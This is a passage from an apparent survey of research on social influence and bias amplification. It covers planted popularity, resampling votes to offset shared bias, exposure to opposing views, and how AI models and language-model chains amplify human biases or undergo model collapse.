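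Success can also be a poor guide to whom to copy. Mesoudi and Whiten describe a 2007 experiment by Efferson and colleagues with Bolivian herders and farmers. Participants who saw everyone's choices did better than those who saw the choice of the previous round's highest earner. This may be partly because the highest earner in a single round has often made an ordinary choice and been lucky.

When the benefits are less obvious, experienced members can pass on what they have learned. Baum and colleagues (2004) let groups of four choose between anagrams with a small immediate payoff and anagrams with a larger, delayed one, and regularly replaced the longest-serving member. The groups gradually settled on the more profitable choice. Longer-serving members steered newcomers towards it, partly by telling them about the payoffs. Some of this information was inaccurate, but it encouraged the right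 choice.

### When early popularity washes out

Outside the laboratory, a planted error is often early popularity, as when a mediocre song gets a lucky start in the charts. Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, gives a condition for whether the lead lasts. The worse option stays ahead only if people go on choosing it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15 per cent of people would choose it independently, but by chance 95 per cent of the first group do. If the next group gives equal weight to its own preference and the crowd's choices, 55 per cent choose it. If the two groups are the same size, the combined share falls to 75 per cent, so the third group is under less pressure to choose it.

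Van de Rijt applied this test to earlier experiments that had become known for showing how strongly people influence each other.

| What people chose | Earlier choices for the promoted option | Next choices for it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An obviously wrong answer about the length of a line | 100% | 37% |
| The same, after one person had answered correctly | 87.5% | 9% |
| The wrong urn, in a game with coloured balls | 90% | 77% |
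| One of two identical wines | 100% | 66% |
| A petition with over a million signatures instead of under 100 | 99% | 52% |
| A crowdfunding project with four donations instead of none | 100% | 89% |

Social influence had a clear effect in all these experiments, but the promoted option always lost part of its lead. The same happened when Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts inverted a download chart of 48 unknown songs partway through an experiment. In 20 pairs of songs, the inversion put ahead the song that had been less popular and that independent listeners also liked less. In every one of these pairs, the song those listeners preferred then narrowed the gap, despite its lower place on the chart.

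A false lead could still stop shrinking before it disappears, as van de Rijt acknowledges. He therefore ran a longer experiment on Mechanical Turk with seven choices between pairs of pictures, texts or pieces of music, and gave the less popular option a false lead at the start. The other option ended up firmly ahead in every trial.

Van de Rijt defines the "better" option as the one most people would choose if they saw nobody else's choices. That standard is reasonable for wallpaper, but on a question of fact it includes any bias people share. A group that "corrects itself" on such a question may therefore be returning to its members' usual mistake, like the groups who watched the light.

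The correction can also be slow, because people in van de Rijt's setting see all earlier choices and not just the latest wave's. Planted votes then stay in the total, and later votes only dilute them. Suppose the total starts with eight fake votes and each new person's choice reflects 46 per cent of the lean in the total, as in the dot experiment. When the total reaches *i* votes, the latest vote has multiplied its lean by

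1 − (1 − 0.46)/*i*

so each new vote makes less difference than the last. After 40 people, about 39 per cent of the planted lean would remain, compared with 2 per cent after five waves of eight. It would take more than 10,000 people to reduce it to 2 per cent. An experiment that stops after a few hundred choices could easily mistake such a slow decline for a permanent effect.

### Random votes on real comments

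In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor ran a five-month experiment on a working news site similar to Reddit, where users vote comments up or down and see the resulting score. They randomly gave some new comments a fake up-vote or down-vote and left the rest alone. Of the 101,281 comments studied, 4,049 received a fake up-vote and 1,942 a fake down-vote, according to Observatório da Imprensa, a Brazilian site about the press.

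The first person to see a comment with a fake up-vote was 32 per cent more likely to vote it up, and such comments ended with scores 25 per cent higher on average, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Fake down-votes attracted more down-votes, but also up-votes from people who apparently wanted to correct them. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out in the final scores.

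The 25 per cent increase was small in absolute terms. Users rated the comments 308,515 times in all, according to UPI (2013), or about three times each, so the average score cannot have been much above three. A quarter of that is less than one vote. On average, a fake up-vote therefore added less than one real vote, as we would expect below the lock-in threshold.

The dot formula doesn't explain why only the up-votes had a lasting effect. It treats upward and downward pushes alike, and a general tendency to vote comments up would change where scores settle without making down-votes fade faster. People must have responded to the down-votes differently, perhaps because they thought the votes were unfair. Watts suggested to MIT News that the asymmetry might reflect a generally positive atmosphere on this site. The asymmetry also varied by topic, with fake up-votes raising scores for comments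 on politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those on economics, IT or general news.

An experiment on Reddit had a different result. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, gave random votes to new posts and comments and recorded the scores four days later, minus the planted vote.

| | After a fake up-vote | After a fake down-vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
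| 93,019 posts | 11% higher | 5% lower |
| 96,486 comments | no reliable change in the average | 37% lower |

On Reddit, down-votes did lasting damage, especially to comments. A likely reason is that the site uses scores to determine what people see first, so a comment that drops down the page gets fewer readers who might correct an unfair vote. Van de Rijt explicitly excludes such cases by assuming that unpopular options remain as easy to find as popular ones.

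The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a few posts and comments with enormous scores strongly affect the averages. Tests that compare the whole distribution of scores are less sensitive to these extremes, and they also showed that the fake votes made a difference.

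## Correcting the sample each wave sees

Fresh evidence and feedback do not remove a shared bias, and few people correct for it when they read a tally. Hardy and colleagues therefore tried correcting the tally itself. Before passing on a wave's votes, they resampled them, redrawing the votes so that those against the group's bias were more likely to appear.

### How the votes are redrawn

The method borrows a model that psychologists use to score tests, in which a right answer may mean either a strong candidate or an easy question. Here, a green answer may mean either a person who leans towards green or a display that looks green:

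log-odds of green = γ of the display + β of the person

In Experiment 2, each person judged 16 displays, and those answers gave an estimate of the person's β. From wave 2 on, 224 people's answers to the same display gave an estimate of its γ. The fit used neither the true numbers of dots nor any outside information about who was biased. It also left out the social weight α, so that the method would work even if nobody knew what the voters had seen.

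Each vote then gets a weight:

weight = (probability of this vote from an unbiased judge) / (probability of this vote from this person)

The unbiased judge has a β of zero and looks at the same display. The researchers divide the eight weights by their total to get probabilities, then draw eight votes with those probabilities. The same vote can come up more than once, and each person in the next wave gets a separate draw.

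If a display favours neither colour and everyone has a β of 0.268, each person chooses the colour favoured by the bias with probability 0.567, while an unbiased judge would do so with probability 0.5. A vote for that colour has a weight of 0.5/0.567 = 0.88, and a vote against it has a weight of 0.5/0.433 = 1.15. If six of the eight people voted for the favoured colour, the weights of their votes add up to 5.3, and the weights of the other two add up to 2.3. The favoured colour therefore has a 70 per cent chance on each draw, and the next wave sees 5.6 votes for it on average instead of 6. Individual draws vary a lot, and just over half the viewers would still see six or more votes for the favoured colour, while one in seven would see a tie.

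This small correction is about the right size. Groups of eight such people produce 4.53 votes for the favoured colour on average, and redrawing lowers this to 4.07. The average stays above 4 because the method can only reuse votes that somebody cast, so if all eight people choose the favoured colour, the next wave still sees eight out of eight.

Suppose people vote green with probability *q*, while unbiased judges would do so with probability *p*. If each green vote counts *p*/*q*, green's expected total is *q* × *p*/*q* = *p*, as it would be with unbiased judges. The weights preserve the evidence from the dots because it is part of *p*. If the dots add 0.4 in log-odds towards the correct colour, a biased group produces 5.3 correct votes on average when the correct colour is the favoured one, and 4.3 when it is not. After redrawing, the average is between 4.7 and 4.9 in both cases.

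Resampling also gives biased people the same average weight as everyone else. Someone who says green with probability *q* has an average weight of *q* × *p*/*q* + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) = 1. Their votes count for less when they match their bias and more when they go against it. Hardy and colleagues confirmed that the algorithm passed on different people's votes at similar rates.

However, a very surprising vote can dominate a tally. If someone who says green 95 per cent of the time calls an evenly balanced display blue, that vote has a weight of 10. Alongside seven unbiased voters with weights of 1, it would fill nearly five of the eight places on average, even if the person had pressed the wrong button.

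### Two experiments

Experiment 2 had 2,464 participants and 14 networks in each condition. Everyone in a network had the same paid colour, which was blue in half the networks and green in the other half. Experiment 3, with 960 participants, tested a harder case, in which the most biased people are also the most visible, as often happens on social media.

| | Alone | Network, votes not corrected | Network, votes resampled |
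| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experiment 2: chose the paid colour | 54.0% | 56.7% | 54.5% |
| Experiment 2: correct | 57.4% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Experiment 3: chose the paid colour | 52.7% | 57.6% | 54.0% |

In Experiment 2, resampling removed about four-fifths of the increase in bias and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy between the two kinds of network could be due to chance. Hardy and colleagues also found that 56.4 per cent of the votes people saw in ordinary networks favoured the colour the viewer was paid for, compared with 50.8 per cent after resampling. The share of correct votes rose slightly, from 62.3 to 64.0 per cent.

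Resampling may not have removed the amplification completely. In the main analysis, the remaining half-point difference from solo judges could easily be due to chance. In the preregistered analysis, which also allowed for differences between networks, the difference came close to statistical significance.

People in both kinds of network saw a tally, and only its contents differed, so the mere presence of other people's votes can't explain the extra bias. In Experiment 1, people who saw a tied vote seemed more biased than solo judges, which was puzzling. That gap was small in Experiment 2. The estimated β was about 0.19 over 3,758 judgements after ties, and the solo judges' 54 per cent corresponds to about 0.16.

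In Experiment 3, the first wave judged alone and the second saw eight votes drawn from the first. Someone with twice the estimated bias was twice as likely to appear in each draw. Seeing these votes once raised the lean towards the paid colour from 2.7 to 7.6 points above one half. For the resampled group, the researchers also divided each weight by the voter's chance of appearing, which reduced the lean to 4.0 points. Accuracy was 59.4 per cent without the correction and 59.9 per cent with it, a difference well within chance. Because only one wave saw any votes, the experiment can't show whether the correction would keep working over many waves.

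### Networks with a few very visible people

Each wave in these experiments passed its votes to only eight people, whereas online a few people can reach much of the audience. Hardy and colleagues simulated networks of 64, 128 and 256 people in which everyone saw eight others, but a few people appeared in far more tallies than the rest. They ran 100 sets of simulations for each combination of network size and three degrees of inequality. The same simulated people stayed for eight rounds, so they could influence each other back and forth.

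Resampling reduced the amplification and slightly improved accuracy in all nine combinations. The simulated people followed a formula fitted to Experiment 1, so this is evidence that the method still works on an unequal network, but not that people on a real network would respond the same way.

Very visible people can distort what others see even if nobody selects votes for their bias. Suppose one person has four friends who aren't friends with each other. The five people have 1.6 friends each on average, but the average person's friends have 3.4, because the popular person is a friend of the other four. This effect is called the friendship paradox. If popular people also behave differently, everyone else gets a misleading impression of what is normal.

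*The friendship paradox* (2026) reports an experiment on this, using games in which the payoff from an activity rises as others do more of it. Participants who saw only their neighbours' behaviour did more of the activity on average than participants with full information, in both networks tested and at every level of connectedness. Others then observed this increased activity.

Hardy and colleagues suggest that resampling might reduce such distortions. The version from Experiment 3 could be adapted by giving less weight to people who appear in many tallies, but that experiment tested visibility linked to bias, not to popularity.

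### Whose average counts as unbiased

The method's main limitation is that the answers alone can't distinguish people who all lean towards green from displays that all look slightly green. In the model, adding 0.268 to every person's β and subtracting it from every display's γ leaves all the predicted answers the same. Hardy and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that biases average zero across the population, which was reasonable because they had paid equal numbers of people for blue and for green.

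If they had paid everyone for green, the fit would have attributed nearly all the bias to the displays. The weights would have stayed close to 1, and the bias would have grown much as it does without resampling. So the method can bring a biased group closer to a wider population but cannot remove a bias the whole population shares.

In other settings, Hardy and colleagues suggest using the population's actual average bias as the target. Suppose two-thirds of the population have a bias of 0.268 towards green and one-third have the same bias towards blue. The average is then 0.09 towards green, so everyone's target would include some of the larger group's bias. On a neutral display, blue-biased groups would see about 4.1 green votes out of eight after redrawing, which is slightly past an even split.

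An average can also be a poor target when one group knows more. In the sea-ice experiment in *Social Learning and Partisan Bias in the Interpretation of Climate Trends*, liberals' first forecasts were right more often than conservatives'. Redrawing each group's answers to match the average of the two would show conservatives more correct answers and liberals fewer. Hardy and colleagues consider it an advantage that their method doesn't require knowing the truth, but this also means the method can't distinguish being unusually well informed from being biased.

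Somebody therefore has to choose the reference population, and the statistics don't determine whether it should be a platform's users, a country's voters or people with relevant expertise. Changing the counts also raises a question of honesty, because the participants did not know which condition they were in, and someone who read "6 of 8" could not tell that the original count was 7. Changing a vote count without telling viewers is harder to defend than selecting posts for a social media feed, where a real person still wrote every post shown.

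From sixteen answers, the method can estimate one person's β only to within about 0.5 in log-odds, which is more than the typical bias, though such errors tend to even out over a group. The method also needs people from different groups to judge some of the same items. If green-biased people saw one set of displays and blue-biased people another, the fit couldn't separate people's biases from the contents of the displays. For social media, Hardy and colleagues propose estimating users' biases from the political leaning of the links they share.

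Finally, the correction requires some disagreement in the group. If 96 per cent of people choose green, as in a group that has locked in, all eight members of a wave will choose green about 72 per cent of the time, leaving no other votes to redraw.

### Correcting a bias that everyone shares

Outside knowledge can make up for the lack of an unbiased population. For example, people tend to underestimate large numbers, and Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, measured this bias using earlier questions with known answers. They found that the logarithm of a group's median estimate was typically about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. Dividing the logarithm by 0.9 therefore corrects a median estimate of 250,000 to about a million.

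They then had 216 students, in groups of 12, answer 36 questions about large quantities. Each student gave an estimate, saw between one and eleven estimates from others in the group, and answered again. Depending on the condition, the software chose these estimates at random, took those closest to the group's median, or took those closest to the corrected value.

The groups' median estimates improved most in the last condition, and by significantly more than with random selection. Choosing estimates near the uncorrected median was no better than choosing at random. This would be expected with a shared bias, because the median is biased too.

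Jayles and colleagues showed participants only real estimates, as in resampling, but selected them to match an external standard instead of the population's average. The same approach could work for the dot task. An experimenter could measure people's shared bias using displays with known dot counts, then set the target accordingly. This isn't possible for questions whose answers nobody can check, or where the size of the bias varies unpredictably from one question to the next.

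### Showing people the other side

A more familiar remedy is to show people opposing views. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) offered American Twitter users $11 to spend a month following an automated account that retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and others on the opposite side. Republicans who received the offer became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale. Among those most attentive to the messages, the estimated shift was 0.60 points. Democrats showed no reliable change.

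Bail and colleagues could not establish why this happened. Republicans may have reacted against the opposing arguments, or they may have reacted to seeing more politics in general or to the prominent figures who wrote the messages.

Later experiments suggest that such a backlash is not typical. *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side* found little evidence that visiting the other side's more extreme news sites increases polarisation. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* describes a two-month experiment in which seeing news from the other side on Facebook reduced hostility towards political opponents.

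Removing agreeable material does not clearly help either. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports an experiment with 23,377 users that reduced what some of them saw from like-minded sources for three months around the 2020 American election. It did not find that such sources were polarising. Conversation may help more than changing what people see. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* found that talking to a supporter of another party reduced polarisation, although less so when the two people disagreed about the issue.

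The political studies measured attitudes that people may have held for years, while the dot experiments measured a one-second judgement with a correct answer and a cash reward. Comparing their results therefore doesn't show that resampling is better than exposure to opposing views. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work less well on beliefs tied to people's identities.

Resampling might still avoid some causes of a backlash, since the views come from a person's own network and don't need a party label. The sea-ice experiment gives only mixed support for the idea that labels matter, because liberals who could see their neighbours' politics still improved reliably more than the control group.

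*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a more recent field experiment, tested five ranking algorithms against the platforms' usual ones on the real feeds of 9,386 social media users recruited in 2024. Four of the five were designed to reduce polarisation. One of these replaced political and social posts with "bridging" posts on such topics, which were likely to appeal across political divides. The experiment found a statistically significant reduction in polarisation, which is encouraging for the general idea of changing what people see without changing whom they follow. But choosing posts for their broad appeal is different from redrawing a network's opinions to match a population. Hardy and colleagues have tested the latter only with coloured dots.

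## Chains in which some of the learners are trained models

A link in a chain can be a computer model that has learned to imitate people's judgements and then shows its own judgements to other people. Many such models give the answer to which they assign the highest probability, like the maximisers in the village with two dialects, so they can turn a slight lean in their training data into a strong one. A single model can also reach a huge audience. If eight people each consult a different earlier judge, the judges' chance errors tend to cancel out, but if all eight consult the same model, they receive the same errors. Anyone who then treats their votes as independent counts the model's judgement eight times.

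### Fifty people, a model and fifty more people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) built a chain of this kind using pictures of faces. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each group for half a second, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "more sad" slightly too often, mostly in the first quarter of the session.

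The researchers then trained an image-recognition network, a program that learns to classify pictures from labelled examples, on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new groups of faces. Fifty new people judged 150 groups alone and another 300 with the network's help. For each of those 300, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer, and could then change their own. The researchers measured bias from people's first answers, so people could not have copied the network's answer to the same faces.

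In a human-only chain, people took the network's place. They saw 100 answers from the first group and then judged ten new sets of faces by themselves. Another 50 people saw those judgements one at a time, as the others had seen the network's.

| Share of "more sad" answers | Chain with the network | Human-only chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First group of people | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| Second link (network or people) | 65.3% | 54.8% |
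| New people, judging alone | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New people, while seeing the second link's answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The people who saw the network's answers became more biased, from 50.7 per cent in the first of six blocks to 61.4 per cent in the last. In the human-only chain, neither the second link nor the final group showed a reliable increase. The human-only result is compatible with the dot experiment, where people saw eight votes at once before they answered. Here they saw a single vote after answering, from a source that leaned only slightly towards "more sad".

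Glickman and Sharot also swapped the labels. When people believed that the network's answers came from another person, their own "more sad" answers rose from 50.5 to 55.3 per cent. When they believed that human answers came from an AI, the figure rose from 49.0 to 54.6 per cent. So the content and the label both mattered, but the label had more effect on whether people changed their answer in a disagreement. They switched about 32 per cent of the time when they thought they were disagreeing with an AI, whether or not they were, and 11 to 17 per cent of the time when they thought it was a person.

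Even in the last block, people were no more biased than the answers they saw. The network exaggerated the bias, and people then moved towards its answers.

### Why noisy answers make a biased model

To find out where the exaggeration came from, the researchers trained the same kind of network on different sets of labels.

| Labels used for training | Lean of the labels towards "more sad" | Lean of the network |
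| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct answers with 3 per cent switched | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's answers, 63 per cent of them correct | 3 points | 15 points |
| Random answers, 53 per cent of them "more sad" | 3 points | 50 points |

Random labels contain no information about the faces, so the best guess is always "more sad", the slightly more common label. The network gave that answer every time. With correct labels, the network could use the faces, so the slight bias toward "more sad" stayed small.

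People's answers fall in between. They were right about 60 per cent of the time on the happier groups. A perfect maximiser that learned this would call nearly all of those groups happy, and most of the bias would vanish, as it did when each child in the village heard three plurals. The network fell far short of that, with 66 per cent accuracy after learning from people, although it reached 96 per cent with correct labels. Its overall figures imply that it was right on about 81 per cent of the sadder groups and 51 per cent of the happier ones, compared with 66 and 60 per cent for people. Presumably it could recover only part of the evidence from such noisy answers, and otherwise gave the slightly more common answer. If so, a model that learned more from the same answers would exaggerate the bias less.

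A model can also make people's judgements more accurate. In another experiment, people estimated what share of dots were moving to the right, and saw estimates from one of two simple programs. One program gave correct estimates, and the other's were about 25 percentage points too high. People's own later estimates became more accurate with the first program and more biased with the second. The two programs had equally strong effects, but people believed that the accurate one had influenced them more.

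Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for photos of financial managers, 85 per cent of the pictures showed white men. After seeing some of these pictures, people picked a white man as the most likely financial manager 38.2 per cent of the time, up from 32.4 per cent. A control group that saw abstract patterns showed no rise. The question has no exact right answer, so the experiment shows a shift towards the model's output more clearly than a shift away from the truth. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people paired with a moderately biased model favoured whichever racial group the model favoured.

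### Whether the loop would keep growing

The face experiment ran for only one cycle, although it is often described as a feedback loop. Nobody trained a second network on the answers of the people the first had influenced.

The network turned a lean of 3.1 points into one of 15.3, a fivefold increase, and the next people took on an average of 6.4 of those 15.3 points, or about 42 per cent. Multiplying the fivefold increase by 42 per cent gives 2.1. This rough calculation suggests that the lean would about double with each trip round the loop if both rates stayed the same. The corresponding figure for the dot networks was 0.46, and any figure below 1 means that an added lean shrinks with each trip.

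The figures could not stay the same for long, since a lean can't exceed 50 points. People may also lose the bias once they stop using the model, just as they lost their initial bias with practice. Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long the effect lasts.

### Language models that learn from each other

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It can learn from another model's text through examples in its prompt, which leave the model unchanged, or through further training, which changes it. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats both as iterated learning and adapts the mathematics of Griffiths and Kalish.

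Ren and colleagues assume that every model in the chain starts with the same prior, updates it roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and settles on the most probable hypothesis before producing examples for the next model. This makes the models maximisers, so the chain need not return to the prior. They argue that it ends at a peak of the prior, with nearly all the probability on one hypothesis, which would turn a 60/40 prior into a near certainty.

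Maximising alone doesn't guarantee this, since the maximisers in the village kept switching between dialects. A chain stays at the peak only if chance variation in the examples rarely dislodges it. Language models also fit the assumptions imperfectly. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) describes neural networks as still far from ideal Bayesian learners. Ren and colleagues accept that real systems will depart from their assumptions but expect the general trend to hold.

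One experiment used a puzzle about which of five objects turn on a light. A model guessed the rule from some examples, wrote new examples that followed its guess, and passed these to a fresh copy of itself. Over the generations, the copies came to put almost all their confidence in a single rule. The researchers then introduced a bias by calling one object "screen" and adding an instruction to turn off the screen after the experiment. Although the name and instruction were irrelevant to the puzzle, the chains drifted towards rules in which the screen did not turn on the light. The drift was stronger when the examples gave less evidence, as it was for the human maximisers in the earlier models.

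Models can influence each other without retraining. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports herding in populations of identical language models that see the accumulated recommendations of earlier models. This setup is closer to a popularity chart than to iterated learning.

### When models train on model output

By 2024, researchers had established that language models deteriorate if they train on their own output for several generations. In this process, known as model collapse, rare words and ideas disappear and the texts grow more alike. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) asked which features of language change first and whether they change steadily.

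The experiment used two fairly small models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In each of ten generations, a model wrote 50,000 passages, and the next generation trained on them. Every generation started from a fresh copy of the original model, so all the learners had the same prior and nothing but text passed down the chain.

With LLaMA-2, the share of regular verb forms in English rose steadily from 62 to 87 per cent, and regularity also rose in German and Turkish. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wrung" had become "wringed" by the third generation, while "went" usually survived to the tenth. Irregular forms of common words also survived best in the simulations by Dowman and colleagues.

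Compositionality, a measure of how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by the third generation and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The early rise could have come from the models making inconsistent human text more regular, so Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with artificial text that was completely regular from the start. The score still rose slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33.

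The steady amplification that Ren and colleagues describe would not produce such a reversal. Guo and colleagues attribute it to a pressure for the language to be easy to learn, with no matching pressure for it to be useful to a reader. This pressure makes the language more systematic at first, but later it also removes distinctions that a reader would need. In support of this, the variety of meanings in the text barely changed over the first three generations but had shrunk considerably by the tenth. Researchers who stopped after three generations would have concluded that training on model output improves this aspect of language.

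The two kinds of starting text led to similar final scores, which Guo and colleagues take as a sign that the chains were approaching the models' prior. That is plausible, but nobody measured the prior separately, and the scores were still falling when the experiment ended.

### Stories passed along by people and by models

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, gave ChatGPT-3 material from earlier human studies and found that, like people, it favoured negative, threatening and stereotypical content. *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story* later compared chains of three retellings and found that ChatGPT reduced a story to a competent summary in the first retelling and changed it little after that. In the human chains, 55 to 60 per cent of the words and concepts were new at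 each retelling.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) followed stories for longer, but in grids instead of chains. All the stories began with a man called John who can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it. In each of 25 rounds, a new contributor at every place in the grid chose a neighbour's story and elaborated on it. One grid contained only people, one contained only the language model GPT-4o, and one contained both.

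The people's stories stayed close to the seed and still included John, the cat and the keys at the end. GPT-4o's stories soon dropped these elements and drifted towards themes such as dreams and outer space. They were the most varied at first but became more alike over the rounds. The mixed grid started with less variety than the all-model grid and finished with more.

The human grid had the least variety overall, probably partly because its stories all still resembled the seed, so the low variety doesn't mean that people had the strongest shared bias. The model's stories no longer resembled the seed and were converging on the kind of story the model tends to produce, as a chain of learners with a shared prior should.

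The numbers of contributions imply there was only one grid of each kind, so a lucky early story could have influenced everything after it. The instructions also asked for creative additions, which makes drift more likely. A larger version, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, involved 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. According to *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, the all-model populations again lost diversity, while the mixed ones balanced diversity and creativity better.

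More recent models can make texts calmer when they retell them, although ChatGPT-3's preferences might suggest that models would make stories more alarming. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each told to share the important parts with the next. Of 26 facts in a news article, about nine survived. Most of the loss came in the first 20 steps, after which the text was fairly stable. Readers remembered fewer facts from the final versions than from the originals, but found the final versions more credible and polished. Texts that started out very emotional or very certain became calm and moderately confident. In the human conversations about triclosan, by contrast, negative statements outlasted positive ones. The comparison is loose because the material differed and Ghafouri and Ferrara ran no human chains, but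 it suggests that the direction of drift depends on who or what retells the text.

### Keeping the human data

The obvious remedy for drift is to keep the original human data in the training set instead of replacing it with model output. Guo and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gerstgrasser and colleagues that adding each generation's output to the existing data, including the human text, prevents model collapse. The original text still contains the rare words and ideas that the models tend to lose.

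A bias is harder to stop in this way, because the human data usually contain it too. Suppose that each model shows 1.2 times the lean of its training data. If a share *f* of those data is original and the rest comes from the previous model, the lean, measured as a multiple of the human one, is

new lean = 1.2 × (*f* + (1 − *f*) × old lean)

The table compares different mixtures. In the third row, the training set keeps all data from earlier generations, so the share of human data shrinks as equal batches of model output are added.

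| Training data after the first generation | Generation 1 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the previous model's output | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| One-tenth human, the rest from the previous model | 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| All human and model data so far | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Half human, half from the previous model | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The human data have the same role as the independent jurors in the mixed jury. In this example, the lean levels off only if more than a sixth of the data in each generation are human. If all data are kept, the lean keeps rising slowly and reaches about 2.4 by the fiftieth generation. No mixture brings it below 1.2.

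The limited evidence is consistent with this. Wang (2025) reports in *Bias Amplification* that GPT-2, an early language model, became more right-leaning with each generation of training on its own output. Preservation and Accumulation, remedies named for keeping earlier data, did not stop this shift, even where they reduced model collapse. The shift and the collapse also involved different sets of neurons, which suggests that fixing one may not fix the other.

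Ren and colleagues found something similar when a language model invented acronyms. Each seed contained 20 examples, two to ten of which were common words. When the model learned only from the previous generation's examples, common words eventually made up 85 per cent of its acronyms, averaged over five seeds. The figure was 84 per cent when it learned from a random selection of all the examples so far, including the seed. The seed could do little to limit the increase, because its share of the pool fell to a half after one generation and a tenth after nine.

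Researchers can also use the original data to check what the models produce. In the puzzle about the light, Ren and colleagues had an outside program test each new rule against the eight original examples, so that the model could correct it. The final rules fitted more of those examples. But in all four models tested, the planted bias about the screen was at least as common as it was without the checks. The original examples were compatible with the bias, so checking rules against them couldn't remove it.

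The effect of the check also depends on what it selects for. Guo and colleagues discarded 30 per cent of each generation's passages before training the next model. Discarding passages at random made almost no difference, and compositionality still fell to 0.33. Discarding those whose meaning was hardest for a reader to recover in tests kept it at 0.48. Even then, the share of regular verbs rose from 62 to 71 per cent, since "wringed" is as easy to understand as "wrung".

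Fresh human input may also help, depending on where in the chain it enters. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Readers found the stories from chains of AI agents more creative than those from human chains, but the AI stories were more alike. When one person did the planning in an otherwise AI chain, the stories were more varied and no less creative, and the added variety lasted through all the later stages. A person who did the revising also added variety but made the stories less creative, while a person who wrote or reviewed the draft added much less variety. The AI agents tended to keep and elaborate on whatever they received, so an unusual plan had a good chance of reaching the final version.
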